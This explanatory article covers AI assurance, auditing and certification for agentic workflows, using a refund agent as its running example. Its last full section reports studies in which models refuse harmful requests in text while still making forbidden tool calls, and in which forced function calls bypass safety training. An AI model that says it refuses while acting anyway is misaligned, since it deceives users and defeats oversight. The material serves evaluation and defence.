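# How AI assurance frameworks cover agentic workflows

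## What is AI assurance, and what is an agentic workflow?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that other people can rely on a claim about it. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term came from accountancy, and practitioners later adapted it to fields such as cyber security and quality management. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

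An agentic workflow is the whole process in which one or more AI agents, ordinary software and people complete a task in several steps. An agent is a system in which a model (usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text) chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out using tools.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, asks a member of staff to approve any amount over 200 euros, issues the payment and emails the customer. The shop's bank and its board might reasonably want to know whether the approval step works, and assurance is meant to give them an answer they can rely on.

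### From a claim to a report

An assurance engagement starts from a claim. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on its values, stated conditions and a period over which it applies. For a shop's refund agent, a statement that comes close to this is "Between January and June, no refund over 200 euros left the shop's account before a member of staff had approved it." "The refund agent is trustworthy" is too vague, because nobody could say what would make it false.

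The auditor then needs criteria, the requirements against which to judge the evidence. Here they come from the shop's approval rule, which may first need to specify whether delivery costs count towards the 200 euros and whether two refunds on the same order are added together. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A rule that doesn't say how to treat split refunds is incomplete. The UK government's guide likewise says of published technical standards that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

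Accountants judge evidence by both its quantity and its quality. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international auditing board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, calls these sufficiency and appropriateness. Ten thousand payment records are plenty, but they are poor evidence for this claim if none of them shows who approved the payment.

The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach a finding, which can be more or less firm. Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner (the person who carries out the engagement) may give reasonable assurance by reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then stating an opinion. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves more risk, and the practitioner reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. If the evidence supports neither level of assurance,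 and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the readers, the practitioner must decline to conclude or withdraw from the engagement.

The last link is a written report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, lists what the report should include: the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions stay valid, and recommended fixes. For the refund agent, one condition might be that the shop keeps the same model and approval rule.

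### Evaluation, audit, certification and attestation

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter once money or law depends on them.

An evaluation measures something. For example, it might show that a model chose the right refund category for 94 of 100 test messages, but not whether 94 is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic process that can draw on both evaluation and verification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the general vocabulary for checking products and organisations against requirements, describes an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils those requirements. The auditor must know the requirements beforehand to tell which information is relevant.

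Certification is a statement that an object has met a set of requirements. In ISO/IEC's scheme, an independent body issues the certificate only after someone has examined the object and someone has reviewed the results and decided that the object meets them. The certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a formal statement that the certifying body is competent and impartial.

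Two professions define attestation differently. For ISO/IEC, it means issuing any statement that an object has met its requirements, including a supplier's statement about its own product, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a declaration. Accountants use the word more narrowly. In an IAASB attestation engagement, one party, normally the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and an independent practitioner reports on whether that measurement is free of material error. For example, the shop might count its own unapproved refunds, and the practitioner would test the count. If the practitioner did the counting, IAASB would call it a direct engagement. The accountants' definition is safer for AI, where it is easy to mistake a company's statement about its own system for an outsider's report on that statement.

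People also disagree about where audit ends and assurance begins. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which offers a prototype assurance procedure, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" only for a somewhat punitive check on a system's outcomes, mostly after release. They use "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building and running the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of this. ISO/IEC also uses "audit" more broadly, and its examples of things to audit include processes and services as well as products. This broader use of "audit" suits agents better because a workflow is itself a process.

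### Who does the checking

Suppose a software company builds the refund agent and sells it to the shop. ISO/IEC calls the company's testing of its own product a first-party activity. If the shop tests the agent before buying it, that is a second-party activity, because the shop has an interest in using the agent. A third party is independent of the company and has no interest in using the agent.

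An outside consultant who runs an internal audit on the software company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO/IEC includes consumer regulators among its examples of second parties because they represent the interests of users. Kim and colleagues use a looser test for third parties, requiring only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that test could be met by another department of the same company.

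Accountants also speak of three parties, meaning the roles in a single engagement: the practitioner, the responsible party (who answers for the subject matter), and the intended users of the report. ICAEW requires at least one intended user besides the responsible party. That user can belong to the same organisation, as when a board wants assurance about operations its managers run.

### The parts of an agent

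The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into eight parts, and the refund agent has all of them.

The model interprets the customer's message and works out what to do. Its instructions, typically a standing text called a system prompt, give it a role and limits, such as handling refunds for this shop, following the shop's policy and writing politely. Memory holds information for the model to use. Some of it lasts for a single run, such as the order details the agent has just fetched, and some may persist between runs, such as a note that the customer had a refund in March. Planning is the model's ability to produce a series of steps for a task, so that it looks up the order before deciding on a refund and decides before making any payment.

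Tools connect the agent to other systems. The refund agent has one each for the order database, the policy documents, payments and email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises connections between agents and tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) standardises those between agents. Controls limit what the agent can do, and IMDA lists three main kinds: access controls on what the agent may see or change, guardrails that monitor and constrain its behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Logs record what the agent did. They are used to build an audit record, which is the stored evidence that lets an auditor reconstruct and judge a run.

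A model can only produce text, so it cannot make a payment itself. It can request one through a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and the values to use, such as the payment tool, an order number and an amount. The harness, the code that runs between model calls, acts on this request. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the harness receives the call, routes it to the right function and feeds the result back to the model, and that this loop continues until the harness ends it. The model keeps no memory between calls by itself, so the harness must also supply the information needed at each step.

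Sources differ on how much the harness includes. Hugging Face separates it from the scaffold, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and formatting that shape what the model sees, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it broadly to include where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it checks its work. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter test with four requirements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

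The fourth condition is partly a standard of quality, since a system without such a control would still act, only less safely. But it reflects a useful distinction between instructing a model and enforcing a limit in code. The refund agent's instructions require the model to seek approval for payments above 200 euros, but the model may fail to follow them. The harness also contains ordinary code that holds any payment above 200 euros until a member of staff answers, whatever the model writes.

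"Harness" has a second meaning that causes confusion. An evaluation harness is the software testers use to run a system through a set of tasks and grade the results. It is separate from the agent's harness, which is part of the product.

### What an agent may do, and how freely

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it can take, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. The agent's tools and the permissions on them determine its action-space. An agent that can only read the order database has a small action-space, while one that can change records or move money has a larger one. An agent that operates a whole computer through screen and keyboard can do nearly anything a person at that computer could.

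An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent told to use its own judgement makes more decisions than one given a detailed procedure. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every action; approve the significant steps, with the freedom to take over at any time; give approval only at critical steps or failures; or observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards. The refund agent belongs to the third group, where IMDA's example of a step that needs approval is a payment above a set amount.

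The agent's autonomy and its action-space can change separately. If the shop raises the approval threshold from 200 to 1,000 euros, the agent gains autonomy with the same tools. If the shop instead adds a tool for editing customers' bank details and leaves the threshold alone, the action-space grows.

### Several agents at once

The shop could also divide the job among several agents. IMDA describes three simple patterns. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent sorts the message, another applies the policy, and another handles the payment. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates and calls specialist agents as needed, much as it would call tools. Unlike an ordinary tool, a specialist has its own model and can reason, use tools and call further agents, and the supervisor need not know how it works inside. In a swarm, agents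 work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Real systems often mix these patterns.

The sequential pattern suits a well-defined procedure such as refunds, whereas a swarm may suit open-ended work with several parallel lines of inquiry. Dividing the work also lets the shop give each agent different permissions. Only the last agent in the sequence needs access to payments, so the shop can withhold it from the agent that reads messages from strangers.

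### One refund, step by step

In the single-agent case, a customer might write that a coffee machine arrived broken and ask for 240 euros back. The model reads the message and requests the order, which the harness fetches. The model then requests the policy, finds that it covers damaged goods, and requests a payment of 240 euros. Because the amount exceeds 200 euros, the harness holds the call until a staff member reviews the case and approves it, then passes the payment on. Finally, the model drafts an email and the harness sends it.

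This sequence of steps is the run's trajectory. The payment and the email are its side effects, meaning changes outside the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. An email may say that the money is on its way even if no payment exists, so a tester has to check the payment system.

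A model-level evaluation tests a model's outputs on given inputs, separately from the tools, software and people around it. For the refund agent, an evaluator could write test messages, paste in invented order details and the policy text, and grade what the model produces. The table shows how much of each step such a test would cover.

| Step | What does the work | What a model-level evaluation sees |
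|---|---|---|
| Read the message | The model | The model's reading of a test message |
| Look up the order | The model requests; the harness and the order database respond | The request, but no real lookup |
| Check the policy | A tool fetches the text; the model applies it | The model's decision on a policy text that the evaluator supplies |
| Get approval above 200 euros | The harness holds the payment; a member of staff decides | At most, whether the model mentions the need for approval |
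| Issue the payment | The model requests; the harness and the payment system carry it out | The amount and order number in the request, but no payment |
| Send the email | The model drafts; the harness and the mail server deliver | The draft, but no delivery |
| Log the run | The harness | Nothing |

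## Which dimensions do AI audits combine, and how do they reach one verdict?

An audit of an AI model usually covers more than whether its answers are correct. It may also assess governance (how the developer manages risk), fairness (whether the model treats groups of people alike), explainability (whether anyone can explain its outputs), robustness (how it handles odd or hostile input) and ethics (whether its use is morally acceptable). Each dimension needs a different kind of evidence, and someone has to combine the findings before a board or a regulator can act on them.

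Researchers developed most of the methods for single models. In the shop, that is the refund agent's model, which recommends whether to grant a refund.

### The five dimensions on a single model

Governance concerns the developer more than the model. The claim under audit is that the company has the people, rules and records to find risks and deal with them. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a proposal led by Jakob Mökander, gives governance auditors the tasks of reviewing the company's management structures, assembling a dated trail of design choices, training data and tests, and mapping who is responsible for what. For such work, Kim and colleagues wrote a rubric, called a maturity matrix, that sets out best practice for every stage of a system's life, along with interview questions for each person involved. They tried both on a document-tagging tool in a large company and a housing-allocation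 tool in a public agency. The evidence consists of documents, interview notes and grades. Kim and colleagues assume that good process shapes how a system behaves and do not try to prove it, so a high governance grade is weak evidence about the model itself.

A fair model does not treat people worse because of a characteristic that should make no difference. One way to test this is to change only that characteristic. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes an audit in which Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and varied only the names on the résumés. They tested three text-embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can rank how well they match. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons by race and male-associated names in 51.9% of those by gender. They favoured White men's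 names over Black men's names in all 27 comparisons. Because only the names changed, the result is good evidence that names affect the ranking, though it doesn't show what recruiters then did with the list.

Auditors also use numerical criteria, several of which appear in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who deserve approval, and equalised odds also requires the same rate among people who don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 refund claims from one group of customers are valid, and 20 of 100 from another. A model that approves exactly the valid claims satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it approves 50% of one group's claims and 20% of the other's. A perfectly accurate model can satisfy both demographic parity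 and equal opportunity if the groups have equal shares of valid claims, so *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) slightly overstates the conflict in calling the two mutually exclusive. But the shop can't count on equal shares, so it has to choose a definition unless a law supplies one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), for example, derives audit criteria from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms.

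Explainability is the claim that people can get an understandable and accurate account of why a model produced an output. Mökander, Morley and colleagues describe SHAP, a tool that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. If a model scores refund claims from a table of customer data, SHAP might show that the number of earlier returns counted most. But SHAP can miss discrimination through a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.

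Auditors can then score the explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a trust score for each input *x*:

T(x) = α · R(x) + β · F(x), with α + β = 1

R is the stability of the explanation, F is its faithfulness, and each has a default weight of 0.5. An explanation that never changes but is unrelated to how the model works would score 1 for stability, 0 for faithfulness and 0.5 overall. Neither R nor F measures whether a customer could understand the explanation, so finding that out requires a survey of customers.

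Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change, according to *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A tester can run the same tasks on ordinary and altered input and compare the results. The AdvGLUE benchmark measures how well language models perform several tasks when someone has altered the input to mislead them. If the refund model sorts 94 of 100 ordinary messages correctly but only 70 after the tester adds typing errors and misleading phrases, the evidence is a drop of 24 percentage points in accuracy. This result applies only to those alterations, and others may lower accuracy more or less.

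Ethics is the hardest of the five to pin down. It can mean the model's own moral judgement, roughly whether it can tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. Two test suites for language models, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, score this as "machine ethics", beside fairness and privacy, as Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, shows in a comparison of five such lists. It can also mean the acceptability of the whole system, which no benchmark can score. Mökander and colleagues summarise a procedure for that in eight steps:

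1. Describe the system's purpose.
2. Define the standards for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved.
4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Judge whether the benefits and reduced risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
7. Document the results and the reasoning.
8. Review all of this periodically.

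At the fifth step, the shop would have to say whether faster refunds for most customers justify wrongful refusals for a few. The evidence is a record of the shop's reasoning, which others can dispute but can't rerun like a test.

Many frameworks also list privacy, security, safety and accountability as separate dimensions. For privacy, an auditor can measure a model's exposure, which estimates how far it has memorised rare sequences from its training data, but the auditor needs that data to calculate it. For security, a red team (people who play the attacker) can try to poison the training data or get a malicious input past the model. Safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. For accountability, an auditor can check that a named person answers for each decision and that a customer whom the model wrongly refused can get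 the decision corrected.

### The same words in three lists

The EU's best-known list is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist with seven requirements by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in a framework it is now revising. Ethics-based auditing has no fixed list, because each organisation chooses its own principles. Mökander and colleagues observe that published guidelines mostly converge on five: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability.

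| Dimension | ALTAI | NIST framework | Ethics-based auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Data governance sits with privacy; risk management sits under accountability | A function of the organisation, outside the seven characteristics | The organisation can itself be the subject of the audit |
| Fairness | One requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | One characteristic, with management of harmful bias | Falls under justice; the organisation picks and defends a definition |
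| Explainability | Part of transparency | One characteristic, with interpretability; transparency is separate | Falls under explicability |
| Robustness | One requirement, together with safety, security and accuracy | Part of "valid and reliable"; safety and security are separate | No principle of its own; closest to non-maleficence |
| Privacy | One requirement, with data governance | One characteristic | No principle of its own among the five |
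| Accountability | One requirement | One characteristic, with transparency | An aim of the whole procedure |
| Ethics | A heading over the requirements | No characteristic of that name | The heading over everything |

NIST's characteristics have no counterpart to two of ALTAI's requirements: human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being. A company could satisfy every item on NIST's list without considering how its model affects jobs.

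When frameworks use the same term for different things, the shared term can mislead readers more than a missing one would. A "robustness" result under ALTAI may include resistance to hackers and a fallback plan, while NIST uses the word for steady performance. In the trust score for explanations, robustness means the stability of the explanation, even though the model's answers could still be fragile. *Auditing large language models* uses "information security" for the difficulty of extracting training data, which other lists would put under privacy. ALTAI's glossary includes a procedural side of fairness, the ability to seek relief when one's rights are violated, which approval rates don't measure. NIST adds that a model with balanced predictions can still exclude people with disabilities.

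The use of "governance" varies in a similar way. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) groups it with explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness under the label "trustworthy AI". In the NIST framework, "govern" is one of four functions, alongside map, measure and manage, and applies to every stage of risk management.

Even a single scheme can place ethics at two different levels. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the expert group's website for ALTAI, defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, which puts ethics beside robustness. The group's guidelines also list four ethical principles and seven requirements for putting them into practice. One of those requirements is technical robustness, which puts robustness under ethics. So a reader who finds an ethics score of 0.90 in a report has to find out whether it comes from a test of the model's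 moral judgement or is an average of the scores for everything else.

### Checklists, weighted scores and thresholds

A checklist combines dimensions by making sure someone has asked about each. ALTAI's questions include whether the organisation considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one and whether the system has a "stop button". ALTAI sets no weights or pass mark, and it does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets its seven requirements. Its questions bring up problems a team might never have discussed. But many concern whether a measure exists, so an organisation could truthfully answer that it tests for bias even if the tests keep finding it.

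A weighted score multiplies each dimension's score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. A threshold rule sets a minimum for each dimension and fails any system that misses one. Suppose an auditor gives the refund model and its developer 0.95 for governance, 0.95 for fairness, 0.90 for explainability, 0.90 for ethics and 0.40 for robustness. With equal weights, the score is 4.10 ÷ 5 = 0.82, above a pass mark of 0.75. If every dimension must instead reach 0.60, the model fails on robustness.

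The average lets high scores offset a very low one. With the other four scores unchanged, robustness could drop to 0.05 and the model would still reach 0.75. With robustness at 0.40 and the remaining weight split equally among the other four scores, the model would fail only if robustness carried more than a third of the total weight. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, gives low scores more influence, but here it is 0.78, so the model still passes.

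Steinle shows that changing the weights can change which model ranks first. He uses scores from DecodingTrust, which rates models out of 100 on eight dimensions, including three kinds of robustness. When he gave each of those three a weight of 20%, GPT-4 came first with 71.9 and a small Llama-2 model scored 69.7. When he gave 30% to toxicity, meaning how well a model avoids abusive text, Llama-2 came first with 75.8 and GPT-4 fell to 63.6. These models are long superseded, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. A minimum of 50 on every dimension would have failed all eight models in his table, because Llama-2 scored 40.6 for machine ethics and each of the others scored below 50 for toxicity.

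His own remedy is to draw thousands of random weightings, which the user can adjust to favour the dimensions that matter most, and report how often each model ranks first. This helps a buyer choose among candidates, but it is poorly suited to an audit because the best of eight poor models can rank first under every weighting, and a model's score can fall merely because a similar model is added to the comparison.

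The argument for thresholds is that some failures can't be offset. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* calls its conditions for trustworthy AI "non-fungible", meaning that exceeding one requirement can't compensate for missing another. More detailed explanations, for example, don't make up for ranking a job applicant lower because of her name. NIST also says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", though it leaves the thresholds to human judgement.

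When a score falls near a threshold, chance can decide the verdict. If robustness had come out at exactly 0.60 on a test of 100 messages, the 95% margin of error would be about ten points either way. The risk of failing a system that deserves to pass grows with the number of dimensions. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of five tests, and the errors are independent, it passes all five only 77% of the time. An auditor can reduce this risk by using larger samples or by reporting borderline results as undecided.

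Some schemes mix the two rules. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents from 0 to 100 on ten components and adds up the weighted scores. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with no security and full marks elsewhere would get 92. A cap prevents this by limiting the total to 30 if security or either of two other components scores 29.9 or less. But with full marks elsewhere, lowering the security score from 30 to 29.9 drops the total from 94.4 to 30. The cap also doesn't cover the component for whether the user's instruction survives tampering, which has one of the two highest weights, 15%. On the formula alone, an agent could score 0 on that component and still get 85. Nag and colleagues say that the weights still need calibrating against evidence.

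### Layers and structured arguments

*Auditing large language models* combines dimensions by assigning them to layers, each with its own audit. Governance audits examine the developer. Model audits test a model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, covering at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Application audits examine whether a finished product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and how the product affects people.

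Auditors need different access at each layer. A governance auditor needs the most, including access to staff, facilities and internal documents. A model auditor needs the model and its training data, and an application auditor can often work from inputs and outputs. The full governance report goes to the company's management, while at least a summary of an application audit should be public.

Results pass from one layer to another. If a model audit finds that the refund model handles Polish badly, the application auditor should check whether the shop sends Polish messages to staff. The shop's logs should go to the developer, and the governance auditor should check that the developer uses them. The proposal leaves most questions of discrimination to the application layer, because what counts as unjust depends on the use and the country. A model-level fairness score can therefore, at best,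 partly show whether the shop treats its customers fairly.

Layering determines who examines what, but not how to combine the findings. The one exception is that an application with an unlawful purpose fails the audit, however good its model is.

A structured argument starts from the verdict and works down. The top claim might be that the refund model is fit to recommend refunds up to 200 euros. Narrower claims support it, such as that typing errors rarely change a recommendation, and tests and documents support those claims in turn. The auditor also has to explain why the narrower claims, taken together, are enough. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) traces a similar path from a regulation to a claim, then to a risk or policy, a control, the evidence, and the audit. It turns each piece of evidence into a pass or a fail and carries the results upwards, so a failed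 control can invalidate the claim that depends on it.

A poor robustness result then defeats the claim about typing errors, and the auditor must reject the top claim or narrow it, perhaps to messages that a member of staff has read first. Averaging the results would not force this choice. However, the method depends on someone thinking of the right claims. If nobody wrote one about customers who write in Polish, every branch can pass while the model fails those customers. Reducing evidence to pass or fail also discards information about how close each result was to the threshold.

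### What the scores measure

An average gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight on every dimension, although the scores may measure different things. In the worked example, 0.95 for governance could be the share of required documents that the auditor found, and 0.40 for robustness the share of attacks that the model withstood. The average would then treat one missing document in twenty as equivalent to one successful attack in twenty, with no basis for doing so. With maturity grades, even the steps within one scale may be unequal, since moving from grade 1 to grade 2 may take far more or far less work than moving from grade 3 to grade 4.

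Changing the scale of a measure can change the verdict. Suppose the refund model approves 20% of requests from one group and 10% from another. Its demographic parity is 0.50 as a ratio of the two rates, but 0.90 as 1 minus the gap between them. With a threshold of 0.60, the model fails on the first scale and passes on the second, even though it treats everyone the same way in both cases. A threshold therefore makes sense only for a named measure, and someone has to justify it by how people are affected when a model scores above or below it.

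An audit's verdict also depends on who grades the answers. IatroBench, a medical benchmark described in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, looked for harm in 3,600 answers from six models, including the harm of withholding help that a patient needs. A language model acting as judge found no such harm in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful. A refusal looks safe if safety means only avoiding dangerous advice, but it can fail if safety also includes not abandoning the patient. *Auditing large language models* calls this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a metric measures what it is supposed to. It also warns that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so developers who know the test may raise their score without improving much else.

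### Conflicts between dimensions

Improving one dimension can damage another. Training methods that stop a model from memorising personal data generally reduce its accuracy, and NIST notes that the loss can also affect fairness where data are sparse. Steinle cites work in which attackers used explanations to recover private information or copy a model.

Evidence on how fairness and robustness affect each other is mixed. Steinle cites research in which gains in robustness reduced fairness, while *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a study in which each helped the other. The survey also found that most research evaluates one principle at a time, which reveals little about how they interact. An auditor can't assume either result and has to measure both dimensions on the same version of the model. If the developer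 changes the model to improve robustness after the fairness test, the earlier fairness score may no longer hold.

Measurement can reveal a trade-off without settling it. NIST says the decision depends on the values at stake in each setting and should be transparent and justifiable. ALTAI requires organisations to document any trade-off and the reasons for it. A weighted score settles trade-offs in advance, because people choose the weights, often before they know what the trade-offs are. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that weights and metrics will differ between settings, and calls for providers to declare and justify them in a standard format so that oversight bodies can compare them.

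### One verdict or a profile

A single verdict is practical because the shop has to decide whether to deploy the model, and its bank may have no staff who can interpret ten scores. Nag and colleagues similarly justify their composite score by saying that ten numbers are hard to compare across many agents. A single verdict also makes the auditor take a position instead of letting everyone pick the numbers they like from a long profile.

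A profile keeps the information that readers with different priorities need. A shop that gets many fraudulent claims will care more about robustness than one whose staff read every message. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* proposes a public dashboard that shows several fairness metrics side by side, with a notice that such metrics are relative and that no AI is completely unbiased.

An assurance verdict works better when it judges a specific claim, sets a justified minimum for each dimension the claim depends on, and appears beside the full profile of scores. The refund model would then fail for unsupervised use, and the shop could see that it failed on robustness. The level of assurance is separate from how good the system is. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor can in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Similarly, a robustness score of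 0.40 from ten thousand test messages may be much more reliable than a governance score of 0.95 from two interviews.

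## Why can a workflow fail when its model passes?

A refund model passes its audit by giving good enough answers to test messages, but paying the right customer the right amount also depends on what happens between and after the model's answers. Errors can build up over many steps, the model can say it is refusing a refund while issuing it, and the harness can drop a staff member's decision. A run can also break a rule even when no single step does, and agents that behave well alone can do worse in a team. A better model would help with some of these problems far more than with others.

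### Errors over many steps

Suppose each step of a workflow succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the run. The chance that a run of n steps succeeds is then

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.98, this gives 67% for 20 steps and 36% for 50. To get 95% of 20-step runs right, the shop would need each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time. A score of 98% on single messages would look excellent in a model audit, even though a third of the 20-step runs would go wrong.

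The formula assumes that nobody repairs errors. If the agent notices and fixes half of its errors before they matter, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 1%, and 82% of the 20-step runs succeed. If it fixes nine in ten, 96% succeed. Not every step allows such repairs. The agent can safely repeat a failed order lookup, but if a payment request times out and the agent sends it again, the shop may pay the customer twice.

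Errors are also rarely independent. If 2% of messages are so confusing that they derail every step, and the agent handles the rest perfectly, then individual steps and whole runs both succeed 98% of the time. However, correlated errors can make it less useful to have one model check another. An independent reviewer that catches nine errors in ten would cut a 2% error rate to 0.2%, but a second copy of the same model may misread the refund policy in the same way and approve every mistake.

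Agents seem to be weakest at recovering when a step fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business workflows, including refunds. A simulated customer made each request, and the agent passed only if the databases ended up with the required changes and no others. Across 14 models, an average of 80% of failed runs involved an agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup. For Claude Opus 5, the best performer, the share was 96%. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

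In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect when they injected tool faults at random with a probability of 20%. Most models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults. The type of fault may explain the difference, since retrying often resolves a timeout, while an unmet precondition requires a new plan.

### Average success and success every time

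An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates the average success rate over all runs from the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they get every run of a task right. Suppose both average 80% over five runs per task. If the first has an 80% chance on every task, it gets all five runs right on only 33% of tasks (0.8⁵). If the second always solves 80 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 20, it gets all five runs right on 80%. The shop could send those 20 tasks to staff if it can recognise them, whereas the first agent could fail on any claim.

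Real agents fall between these extremes. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged a 66.5% success rate and succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.5% of the tasks. If each run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all 20 runs for only about 0.03% of the tasks, so its failures cluster heavily in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, was more erratic. It averaged 51.7%, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, and solved only 10.9% every time.

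The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on expert-written tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one of five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude. A shop that makes one payment per claim benefits more from consistency, which an evaluation that runs each task once can't measure.

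### Refusals in words and harmful tool calls

When developers train and test models to refuse harmful requests, they focus mostly on text responses. A model that refuses a request in text may still make the tool call that carries it out.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes two early findings, both from before 2025. In one, attackers who forced models to use function calls bypassed the models' safety training more than 90% of the time. In the other, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the same model refused in chat.

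An experiment from February 2026 tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine, and received requests designed to trick it into misusing them. In 219 runs, about 5%, the model attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its final text, even though its instructions said to verify that every call was authorised. Most models did worse when their instructions encouraged tool use. With those instructions, 79% of GPT-5.2's text refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

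Some of these models may have called the tool first and refused afterwards. That might do little harm if the call is a lookup, but refusing after a payment is too late. A good safety score can also mean that the model did nothing. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, largely because it made no tool calls in 74% of all runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, none of the six models stayed within the rules more than 24% of the time. The tests were deliberate attacks, so that figure does not describe ordinary use.

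*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) measured the gap differently. It gave five open-weight models each harmful request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure. It then counted how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe call on the version with tools. The rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, and was 23% for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Command R's low rate is again largely due to how rarely it used tools. It called one on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

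Safety instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The five models are small or old by late-2026 standards. The prompts with tools also named the tool to use, so the presence of tools was not the only difference between the versions. The results are good evidence that a refusal in chat does not reliably predict tool calls in such models, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap in the strongest models.

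### Approvals that the software loses

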